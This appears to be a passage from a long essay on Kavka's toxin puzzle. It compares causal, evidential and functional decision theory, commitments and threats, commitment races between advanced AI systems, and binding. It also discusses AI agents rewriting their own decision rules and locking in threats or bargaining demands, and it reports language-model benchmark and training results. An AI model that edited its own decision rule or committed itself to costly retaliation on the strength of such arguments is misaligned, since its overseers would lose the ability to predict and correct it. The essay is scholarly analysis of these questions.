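| **Policy choice, judged from 5 p.m.** | A reason to judge from before the copying | A variant of CDT | $1,980,000 |
| **FDT** | A way to suppose that a function has a different output | Yes | $1,980,000 |
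| **Spohn's model, decided at 9 p.m.** | A decision that the agent won't reopen | No, it is CDT with a fuller model | $990,000 |
| **Spohn's model, decided before 6 p.m.** | The same, but in place before the copying | No | $1,980,000 |

### What the prediction requires of an artificial agent

Soares and Fallenstein's prediction concerns an idealised CDT agent, one that knows everything relevant about the world and evaluates every possible act. They call such an agent impractical and use it to show what real systems would be approximating. A real program would rewrite itself in the predicted way only if it had at least three things:

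1. **An explicit decision rule.** Some identifiable part of the program has to select acts by their expected causal consequences. If its choices emerge from a large network of learned connections, it has no single rule to replace.
2. **Access to that rule.** The program has to be able to change the rule and make the change last until it has drunk the toxin. Otherwise, it has to fall back on penalties and other outside devices.
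3. **Foresight.** It has to see the offer coming before the scan, and predict correctly what it would do under both the old rule and the new one. Without this, it may rewrite itself too late or not at all.

Present-day language models don't clearly have the first of these, since their choices come from training and from the reasoning they write out. The tests described here measure what models choose and which theory they favour, but don't let a model edit its own rule. Epoch AI describes DTBench as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, on which guessing would score 40%, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. *Kimi likes causal decision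 theory more after RL in twin* shows that training can also shift a model's attitudes. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how it fared against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The model shifted towards CDT because the scoring holds the other 15 answers fixed, so defecting always earns more than cooperating, as it does for a CDT agent who treats its twin's choice as something it can't affect.

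## When a commitment costs more than it wins

In the examples so far, an agent that commits itself to drinking the toxin gains $990,000. But a commitment can still hold after the agent learns something that should change its mind. The disposition behind it may also make the agent carry out threats that have failed, and other people may exploit the disposition.

### A discovery at noon

Suppose there is a 2% chance that at noon the agent will learn that this toxin does lasting harm, which it values at $50 million. If it has committed itself to drinking whatever happens, it gets the million, but it faces a 98% chance of the ordinary illness and a 2% chance of the serious harm:

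$1,000,000 − 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $50,000,000 = −$9,800

The agent would do better to turn the billionaire down. If its commitment has an exception for this discovery, it keeps the million and doesn't drink in the bad case:

$1,000,000 − 0.98 × $10,000 = $990,200

The exception is worth $1,000,000, as long as the scanner counts "drink unless the toxin turns out to be dangerous" as an intention to drink. If the chance of this is a, the commitment with the exception is worth $1,000,000a − $9,800, because the agent will normally drink even if it fails the scan. This is better than the unconditional commitment for any a above zero, and better than turning down the offer if a is above about 1%.

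The exception matters less when the discovery is less likely. If the chance of the discovery is 0.1%, the unconditional commitment is worth $940,010, and the agent should include the exception only if the scanner is more than 95% likely to accept it.

A reasonable scanner would probably accept an intention with an unspoken exception. Dworkin (1985) observes in *Nuclear Intentions* that almost all intentions depend on other things being equal. Someone who intends to repay a loan won't do so if the lender forgives it, and someone who intends to write a conference paper will stop if their children become dangerously ill. A scanner that rejected every such intention would find very few.

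An exception is harmless if the agent expects at midnight that it probably won't apply. It destroys the intention if the agent can foresee that it will:

| The agent will drink unless... | Chance that the exception applies | Effect on the intention |
|---|---|---|
| **The toxin turns out to do $50 million of harm** | 2% | Harmless |
| **Its child becomes dangerously ill** | Very low | Harmless |
| **The money has already arrived** | Almost certain if the scan goes well | Destroys it |
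| **Refusing would leave it better off** | Certain | Destroys it |
| **A doctor of its choice advises against drinking** | High, because it can keep asking doctors | Destroys it |

The last exception fails because the agent will have a $10,000 incentive to make it apply. A report from an independent laboratory would be safer, provided the agent couldn't easily influence the result.

The agent should include the exception at midnight rather than rely on being free to change its mind later. Dworkin argues that a strategy's failure alone is no reason to think adopting it was a mistake, since failure was always possible. The agent knew about the 2% risk, so the discovery wouldn't show that its commitment was a mistake either.

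Gauthier's 1994 theory includes a suitable exception. After the discovery, drinking would leave the agent $49 million worse off than if it had never committed, so it would refuse. But Gauthier also shows how an exception can lose the benefit of a commitment. In another version of the harvest story, the farmer gets 5 and the neighbour 9 if they work alone. If they help each other, the neighbour gets 10, while the farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. A neighbour who helps but gets no help in return gets 0.

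The farmer would like to promise help except in the unlucky case. With that exception, the neighbour can expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8, less than 9, and so won't help. An unconditional promise would persuade the neighbour and give the farmer an expected 6.4. But Gauthier's farmer can't sincerely make that promise, because keeping it in the unlucky case would leave him with 0 instead of 5.

### Threats that fail

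An agent that could make the unconditional promise might also carry out a threat that had failed to deter anyone. Gauthier defended doing so in 1984. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) describes him as arguing that if forming the intention to retaliate has the best expected results, then the intention is rational, and so is retaliating if the threat fails. The argument was about nuclear deterrence, including what Kavka calls special deterrent situations, where only a real intention to retaliate is likely to prevent an attack.

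Lewis (1984) rejects this step in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong.

Lewis also considers an objection on Gauthier's behalf. An agent can't give itself an intention just by muttering "I shall", so it would need to give itself a desire that would motivate retaliation, and retaliating would then satisfy a real desire. Lewis replies that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it would still conflict with the agent's desires taken as a whole. The same could be true of an agent that drank the toxin because of a desire it had acquired in order to form the intention.

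Lewis doubts that actual nuclear deterrence involves the paradox. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived or whether a counterattack could still protect it. The commander could therefore intend to retaliate only if retaliating might do some good. The enemy would still have plenty to fear, because it couldn't count on retaliation being pointless. The agent in the toxin puzzle can't do the same, because it already knows that drinking will do no good.

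Dworkin agrees with Lewis that carrying out a failed threat is irrational, even if committing to it was rational. But Dworkin thinks it is morally wrong even to threaten civilians with nuclear weapons, because the plan works by putting them at risk. If the enemy moved its civilians out of range, the deterring country would have to find a way to endanger them again. Dworkin compares this with an imaginary shield that sends missiles back to their launch sites. The shield might kill just as many civilians, but it would work equally well if nobody lived near those sites. Calculating what a commitment wins for the agent leaves out this kind of objection.

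By 1994 Gauthier had given up the earlier defence, with some embarrassment. He explains why with a story about two farmers who share a lane. The first threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if the second stops helping to maintain it. The second stops helping, expecting the first to do all the work. The first would rather maintain the lane alone than lose it, so carrying out the threat would leave this farmer worse off than never having made it.

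An agent that has to return its neighbour's help normally learns that its promise worked, whereas one that has to retaliate learns that its threat failed. The toxin offer is like a promise in this respect.

Gauthier's two theories agree about the ordinary toxin offer but disagree about riskier commitments. For the second row of this table, suppose that the dangerous discovery had a 0.1% chance and that the scanner accepts only an unconditional intention:

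| What has happened | Gauthier's 1984 theory | Gauthier's 1994 theory |
|---|---|---|
| **The money has arrived** | Drink | Drink |
| **The toxin does $50 million of harm** | Drink | Refuse, so the agent can't form the intention |
| **A threat worth making has failed** | Carry it out | Don't carry it out, so the agent can't sincerely make it |

### Keeping promises without keeping threats

An agent that can write its own rule could use the 1994 theory and never carry out a failed threat, but it may not want to. Suppose a rival plans to take $200,000 from the agent. The agent can threaten a retaliation that would cost the agent another $500,000, and the threat works nine times in ten. If the agent makes the threat and would carry it out, its expected loss is 0.1 × $700,000 = $70,000. Without the threat, it loses $200,000.

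A CDT agent that rewrites itself before the rival decides would therefore commit itself to carrying out the threat, for the same reason that it would commit itself to drinking the toxin. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how well it estimates the rival's reaction. If the threat works only seven times in ten, the expected loss is $210,000, and the agent would have done better to give in.

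MacIntosh argues that under the correct theory, both promises and threats would be rational, and the agent would first change its desires so that it wants to carry them out. An agent that won't make threats avoids an unlikely disaster but may accept a nearly certain loss instead. Keeping a promise also means giving up an advantage available at the time, so MacIntosh thinks it is no easier to explain than carrying out a threat. The two still differ, because an agent that keeps a successful promise remains better off than if it had never promised.

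Gauthier himself weakens the distinction by allowing for general policies. A firm might retaliate against every competitor that cuts its prices, even when it loses money in a particular case. Gauthier considers this rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. The toxin agent might also have one policy for all its commitments. After gaining $990,000 from the billionaire, it could carry out the failed threat against its rival, lose $700,000 in total and still be ahead. Only a threat that cost more than the whole policy was worth would be ruled out.

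So an agent can be disposed to keep its promises without being disposed to carry out its threats, but only if its rule treats the two separately, because a general respect for its own commitments would cover both. The agent also has to consider how others will respond to its rule. Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting people who make threats.

### Commitment races

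A policy of resisting threats works best if others know about it before they commit to making any. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can give each side a reason to commit first, even though everyone would do better to think for longer.

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. If both throw away their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

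Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, which gives others a reason to threaten them. Committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier.

Reasonable-looking commitments can also clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

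Suppose two parties have to divide $1,000,000, and one of them has no use for more than $500,000. The Nash solution gives each $500,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about $333,000 to the one with limited needs and $667,000 to the other. If each insists on the definition of fairness that favours it, their demands add up to about $1,167,000. They may end up fighting over a difference they could have settled by talking before they committed.

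An agent that expects offers like the second billionaire's has a reason to rewrite itself early, before anyone copies its program. Commitment races show that this is dangerous while the agent still knows little about whom it will meet. Kokotajlo once resolved to be "updateless", which in effect means making many commitments at once, and was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

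*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) replies that there is little time pressure. It proposes that each side think carefully, commit itself to a nearly fair demand, and only then look at what the other has done. Penalties would be limited, so slightly incompatible demands would do little damage. If both sides demanded 51% of a pie, for example, the penalties would leave each with 47% instead of destroying the whole pie.

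Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception for opponents that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. By the post's reasoning, the exception would seem harmless, because giving in to those opponents would not encourage more of them. But the exception would let an extreme early commitment win. The author still thought that limited punishments might stop small clashes from becoming disasters.

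The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, proposed a different remedy in April 2026, called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how two sides bargain that leaves both better off, whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could, for example, keep its demand but add a clause for renegotiating if they would otherwise fight. One version would give each side at least the 40% it would have got by conceding completely.

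The two sides wouldn't need to agree about what is fair, but they would have to avoid committing beforehand not to renegotiate. They might also demand more if they expected conflict to be less harmful. Each side may therefore agree to the clause only if the other's demand would be the same without it.

A reader commenting on the agenda argues that smart agents will solve the problem by refusing to reward excessive demands. For example, an agent that considers half fair could accept a 60% demand slightly less than five times in six. The other side would then get slightly less than 50% on average, so it would do better to ask for half. The reply is that this deters only a party that expects it, and one that expected its opponent to give in may already have locked in its demand.

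The reply shows that good strategy on one side can't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show that disasters are likely. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall but criticised common arguments for that view as overconfident.

### Before the agent binds itself

The toxin agent gains nothing by committing early, because the billionaire has already fixed the terms and only its state of mind at midnight counts. If it needs five minutes to commit itself, it can spend the rest of the evening finding out how likely it is to learn something important the next day. Suppose the scanner accepts no exceptions, but a laboratory can tell the agent before midnight whether the toxin will do the $50 million of harm. The agent could then turn down the offer in the 2% of cases where the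 toxin is that harmful and gain $990,000 in the rest. The test would be worth up to 0.98 × $990,000 = $970,200.

An agent considering a commitment should also ask who could exploit it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that others can adapt their strategies to an agent committed to an inflexible, cooperative course. If the toxin agent has bound itself to drink whatever is in the vial, someone could replace the toxin with one that causes a $2 million illness, then offer to switch it back for $1,500,000. The agent would pay, and after drinking the original toxin it would be $510,000 worse off than if it had turned down the billionaire's offer.

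A narrower commitment would prevent this. The agent could bind itself to drink only the original toxin, only if the money has arrived, and only until three o'clock. None of these limits lets it easily avoid drinking, so at midnight it can still expect to drink. If the other party accepts only a broad commitment, the agent has to weigh the whole risk against the prize. With a 2% chance of $50 million in harm and no way to test the toxin, it should turn down the million.

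## Whether the wish to rewrite counts against the original theory

An agent that follows CDT would pay up to $990,000 to have a different decision rule in place before the midnight scan. Some decision theorists think that wishes of this kind show CDT to be wrong. Applied to the toxin offer, their argument goes like this:

1. A correct theory of rational choice endorses its own use.
2. Before the toxin offer, CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT.
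3. Therefore, CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a general version of this argument in *Functional Decision Theory*, mainly using Newcomb's problem and its relatives as examples. Kavka's offer is a harder case for the argument because the billionaire pays for an intention, not a prediction.

### What CDT advises before midnight

The second premise is true if the billionaire lets the agent edit itself. CDT then recommends installing a rule that will make the agent drink, because the edit causes the payment. Under Kavka's actual contract, the agent may have no permitted way to change its rule, and CDT can't recommend an act that isn't available. The agent still wishes it had a different rule, which makes it reflectively inconsistent. But condemning CDT for the wish alone requires a stronger first premise, that a correct theory never leaves its followers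 wishing for another one.

A causal theorist can recommend the edit without thinking that CDT gives bad advice about the afternoon. Making the edit in the evening gains the agent $990,000, and refusing the toxin the next day saves $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that CDT deserves some credit because agents who follow it can recognize its flaws. A causal theorist would say that the agent has instead recognized an opportunity, like someone who is offered ten times the value of a good car and sells it.

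The argument also threatens EDT, since an evidential agent refuses the toxin too and would make the same edit.

### Why a correct theory might have to endorse itself

Yudkowsky and Soares defend self-endorsement partly by pointing to precommitment. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, and avoid the trouble of binding. They also imagine hearing that a beloved daughter has adopted their own theory, FDT. Causal theorists could agree that this was great news, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks in case their children came to believe the correct theory and did worse as a result.

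Both arguments rest on an appeal to utility, meaning how well agents do by their own values. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from this appeal. They consider a theory that recommends its own replacement suspect because its followers can expect to do worse than they would with some other theory.

Parfit would answer that a theory can be true even if people are better off not believing it. A parent might be glad that a nervous child overestimates her chances in an exam and still think the estimate is wrong. Whether the same holds for decision theories depends on whether acts have their own standard of rationality, which Levy and Gauthier disagreed about.

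Yudkowsky and Soares report that two causal theorists, Burgess in a 2004 article and Joyce in a 2015 conversation, consider this inconsistency over time rational. On their view, the toxin agent could rationally want in the evening to become someone who drinks, and rationally refuse to drink the next afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses.

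The dispute is partly about the word "rational". Both sides agree that the agent should edit itself if it can, and they agree on how much money each kind of agent will end up with. They disagree about whether an unedited agent that refuses the toxin has chosen badly. Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2010, when he claimed to have shown only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems, some of them real, and not that it is irrational.

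In a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes, Joyce explains how someone can wish to be different without accepting that the wish counts against their theory. Irene and Rachel each face a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in the account of anyone likely to turn down a further $1,000. Irene turns it down and has the million, while Rachel takes it and gets only the thousand. Rachel admits she would have been better off as Irene's type. But Joyce says she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice, since she would still take the extra thousand if she had Irene's million.

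Yudkowsky objects that Rachel wishes only to be someone who turns down the money, not to have Irene's genes or even her way of thinking, so it is hard to see how she can want to be such a person while disapproving of the choice that defines one.

Joyce's defence works better for the toxin agent. The billionaire pays for the intention to drink, so the agent wants that intention, but it would rather have it without drinking. It can therefore want to be the type of agent that wins the money without approving of that type's choice to drink the toxin.

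### Cases in which any theory would recommend a change

A good rule can fail to endorse itself for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes up a question from the philosopher Brian Skyrms about when decision rules are "self-recommending". Roughly, a rule is self-recommending if, by its own standard, an agent can do no better than to behave as the rule's followers do. Meacham gives three examples in which we shouldn't expect this:

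- An agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before it can bet. It would do better with a rule of always betting on heads.
- An agent cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. By its present values, it would prefer a rule that went on promoting happiness.
- An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. A good rule tells her to stay at home, although going and not drinking would be better still.

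Meacham therefore considers only agents that expect to keep what they have learned, keep their values and follow their rule. The toxin agent meets all three conditions, since it remembers everything relevant, dislikes the illness equally on both days and fully expects to do what CDT recommends. Defenders of CDT need another reason why the agent's wish for a different rule doesn't count against the theory.

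In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence will kill a child unless the parent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. In a gentler version, box A contains a million dollars only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose alphabetically. Agents that choose alphabetically reliably do better than agents that weigh consequences, so an agent that weighs consequences would want to become one that chooses alphabetically. Yudkowsky would think less of a decision rule that didn't recommend this change when a life depended on it. But the story doesn't show that alphabetical order is a rational way to choose.

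For any decision theory, someone can construct a problem that gives its followers a reason to wish they followed a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a mind reader could pay a million dollars only to agents that follow evidential decision theory, and followers of functional decision theory would then have a reason to wish they followed evidential decision theory. So if a correct theory had to endorse itself in every possible problem, no theory would be correct.

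### Does the billionaire reward irrationality?

Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem is no better than the Alphabetical Box. Gibbard and Harper (1978) made this reply to the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Being poor in such a world is no sign of having chosen badly. The toxin offer seems to fit this description well, since the billionaire pays people to be willing to do something painful and pointless.

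Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, accepts Gibbard and Harper's reply but concedes that their opponents can consistently reject it. Suppose a predictor announces that it will give a million dollars to anyone who is about to make the choice that EDT condemns. The announcement makes that choice very good news, so EDT now recommends it, and the predictor cannot carry out the policy. An evidential theorist can therefore deny that a predictor could openly make a practice of enriching irrational people, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

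Evidential theorists can't use this defence in the toxin case. Lewis's proof concerns agents that don't yet know whether the million is there, whereas the toxin agent checks its balance before choosing. EDT then advises against drinking, even though only agents that are going to drink can expect to be paid.

Gibbard and Harper describe a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature, in which people see what is in the closed box before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find the million, and only 100 of those take the thousand as well. The other 9,900 explain that if they were the sort of person who took the thousand, they wouldn't be millionaires. Both CDT and EDT imply that they should have taken it. Gibbard and Harper think leaving the thousand is absurd, and conclude that something must be wrong with judging choices by who gets rich.

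Yudkowsky thinks it is dangerous to judge a choice by how absurd it seems, because it may seem absurd only by the rule one already uses. He imagines Abby, whose brain has a fault that makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. Offered four lotteries, she picks an "eight percent" chance of $100 over a "ninety percent" chance of $10,000, and any other choice would feel absurd to her. She begins to doubt herself only when she notices that removing one of the worse lotteries would make her about $9,000 richer on average.

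Abby's case is a good reason not to treat it as obvious that drinking the toxin is foolish. But it doesn't show that people who find it foolish have a similar fault. Yudkowsky accepts that people can only assess a new decision theory with the judgement they already have, including their judgement that results are what matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question unless there is independent evidence that the rewarded rule is bad. Choosing the alphabetically first option gives poor results in most decisions, so its success in one problem designed to reward it means little. By this standard, it matters which rule leads an agent to drink the toxin. A rule of carrying out every commitment would do badly if a threat failed or the toxin turned out to be dangerous. Gauthier's 1994 rule avoids these losses, so its $990,000 is harder to dismiss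 as a reward for irrationality.

### Is the toxin offer a fair test?

Yudkowsky responds to the Alphabetical Box by counting reflective inconsistency against a theory only in fair problems. His main condition for fairness is that a problem be "decision-determined", meaning that the only facts about an agent that can affect its payoff are what it chooses, or would choose, in decisions it actually faces. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, however they reach the decision. In the Alphabetical Box, two agents who make the same choice can receive different amounts because they used different methods, so the problem fails the condition.

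A causal theorist might prefer a narrower class of fair problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls these "action-determined" and says no other rule can outperform CDT on them. But he thinks a theory should also work when other people predict what we will do. In his discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker, rescuing someone would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and gas, and the driver hopes to be paid $100 afterwards. The driver just wants to know who will pay and has no grudge against rational people.

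The neighbour in Gauthier's farming story has an ordinary motive, wanting help with the harvest, but Kavka's billionaire has none, since he gains nothing from either the intention to drink the toxin or the drinking itself.

As Kavka wrote it, the toxin offer is not decision-determined if the only decision that counts is whether to drink, because two agents who both refuse the toxin can receive different amounts. An agent that sincerely intended to drink it and then unexpectedly changed its mind receives $1,000,000, while one that never intended to drink it receives nothing.

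The offer's dependence on timing leads to the same verdict. Yudkowsky points out that every decision-determined problem is time-invariant, and the toxin offer isn't.

Yudkowsky also says that by an agent's decision he means what it ends up doing, not "any interim resolutions". He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station, and who considered this acceptable as long as he intended to buy gas when he turned in and only then changed his mind. This approach would not fool Yudkowsky's predictor. But Kavka's billionaire pays for the interim resolution itself, so he would have to pay someone who intended to drink the toxin and then changed their mind as the rabbi did.

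Whether the agent's wish counts against CDT therefore depends on whether an agent can intend to drink and then not drink:

| Can an agent intend to drink and then refuse? | What determines the payment | Is the offer fair by Yudkowsky's test? | Does a CDT agent wish for another rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes, whenever it likes** | A separate choice at midnight | Yes | No, it already gets $1,000,000 |
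| **No, the intention always matches the act** | What it will do in the afternoon | Yes | Yes, to gain $990,000 |
| **Only by misjudging itself** | Partly its self-knowledge | No | Yes, to gain up to $1,000,000 |

If agents could form the intention at will and then refuse, the offer would involve two independent choices, one at midnight and one in the afternoon. The offer would then be fair even by the causal theorist's narrower standard. A CDT agent would form the intention, collect the million and refuse the toxin, which is the best possible result. The agent would not wish for another rule, so the case would provide no argument against CDT.

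If the intention always matched the later act, the scanner would in effect be predicting whether the agent will drink. The offer would then be as fair as Newcomb's problem, and the agent's wish for another rule would count against causal decision theory as much as it does there.

Kavka's view is between these. His agent can't plan to intend to drink and then refuse, but it might intend to drink and then refuse by mistake. An agent that knows itself can gain $990,000 by becoming one that drinks. To gain the remaining $10,000, it would have to become one that wrongly expects to drink. Yudkowsky finds the same complication in the hitchhiker case, where it might be best to be someone who sincerely expects to pay the driver and then doesn't.

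In their 2017 account of fair problems, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this complication by requiring that the agent's beliefs be accurate. This excludes agents that are wrong about what they will do. If we also assume that anyone who will drink the toxin has decided to do so by midnight, the toxin offer is nearly a fair problem.

The offer may still be unfair to some agents that are certain to drink. On Kavka's account of intention, an agent with only a bare instruction to drink might fail the scan, while one with a general rule for keeping plans might pass. They would do the same thing but receive different amounts because of how they came to do it, which Yudkowsky's test is meant to exclude. The offer would be fairer under an account of intention that depended less on the agent's reasons.

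Yudkowsky thinks a problem can count against CDT without being perfectly fair. In real life, a driver might misjudge a hitchhiker who blushes easily or has false beliefs about their own honesty. But if the driver's decision depends even slightly on what the hitchhiker will actually do, CDT leaves out something relevant. By the same reasoning, the toxin offer is some evidence against CDT, because whether an agent can form the intention to drink depends largely on what it will do.

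Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows FDT. Payoffs depend only on what people do, but Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. This seems unfair to her, and they admit they don't know a principled way to correct for it. A causal theorist who feels unfairly treated by the toxin offer can reasonably ask for a better definition of fairness before accepting the offer as a fair test.

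### Agents that can't bind themselves

Even if the offer is fair, a causal theorist can blame the lost million on the agent's inability to bind itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends CDT in this way against a puzzle called Satan's Apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but she has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1, and leaving the Garden is worth −10.

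Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If Eve is sure that taking a piece won't affect her later choices, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with a payoff of −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and could stay in the Garden.

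Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is rational to take every piece. In their view, rationality applies to single decisions, with no extra rules for sequences. They compare Eve to an infinite series of advisers, each shut in a cubicle and responsible for one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking that piece, whatever the others do. They write that rational agents in this position may be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

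No one in Satan's Apple reads Eve's mind or predicts what she will do, and her payoff depends only on what she takes. The case therefore seems to be an exception to Yudkowsky's claim that nothing outperforms CDT on action-determined problems, although the exception requires infinitely many choices. It also means that a causal agent can wish for another rule when nobody is rewarding irrationality, so Gibbard and Harper's reply wouldn't cover every case.

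*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* considers binding and other possible solutions to Satan's Apple. It concludes that if these fail, "money pump" arguments, which treat an agent's vulnerability to a sure loss as proof of irrationality, are invalid. This would be some comfort to a causal theorist, since foreseeable losses wouldn't always be evidence of a bad decision rule.

Kavka's ban on devices puts the toxin agent in much the same position as Eve, since it too would do well if it could bind itself. By Arntzenius and colleagues' reasoning, the contract exploits the agent's lack of a useful tool that the contract itself forbids.

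However, they count the ability to make a plan and turn oneself into someone who will follow it unreflectively as a form of binding. Kavka's contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, but it doesn't clearly forbid an agent who already has this ability from using it. If it doesn't, such an agent could win within the rules, and the usual CDT agent would be missing a skill. Gauthier denied that failures of this kind are like a lack of skill.

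This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, according to which a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent ways to bind itself adds to its options, which changes the decision problem. Even if CDT does well in the new problem, that doesn't justify what it recommends in the original one.

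Meacham compares the principle to an earlier defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. As soon as he decides on one city, CDT favours the other. Some causal theorists reply that the problem tends to disappear if he can let a chance device choose for him. But if Death can't predict the device, the man is in a different and much better situation, because he now has a 50% chance of survival instead of almost none. Such a device would be useful, as would knowing everything, but a decision theory also has to advise people who have neither.

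Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't save CDT, because some rules do avoid such results without binding. Under what Meacham calls committal decision theory, an agent works out which complete strategy was best by its initial beliefs and values, and then follows that strategy. If Eve followed this rule, she could take a large finite number of pieces and then stop, although nothing would force her to.

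An agent who followed the same rule would win the toxin prize without a binding device, as would one who used policy choice. Some decision rules therefore allow an agent to win despite Kavka's ban on such devices. A CDT agent may have no permitted way to switch to a committal rule that evening, but this doesn't affect which of the two rules leaves its followers better off.

Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle seems right about the toxin offer. The lost million counts against CDT to some extent, even if CDT would have done well under a more generous contract. But committal decision theory has faults too. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar even if she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial, which is also a problem for policy choice. Meacham accepts that CDT or EDT might still be the most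 plausible theory overall.

The Binding Principle would help EDT more than CDT, which gives causal theorists another reason to be wary of it. In an example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

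A CDT agent ignores this and bets on the Yankees, and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent that hears it will win its bet would rather win $2 than $1, and one that hears it will lose would rather lose $1 than $2. So it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to finish $7 behind. Causal theorists can use this case to show that EDT doesn't always make people richer. But an EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the prediction, so under the Binding Principle its losses wouldn't count against EDT.

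CDT's losses are not always excusable in this way. A CDT agent that can't bind itself until 9 p.m. still won't commit to drinking the second billionaire's toxin, because it can't affect a forecast made at 6 p.m. The Binding Principle would excuse this agent for losing Kavka's million, but not the second billionaire's.
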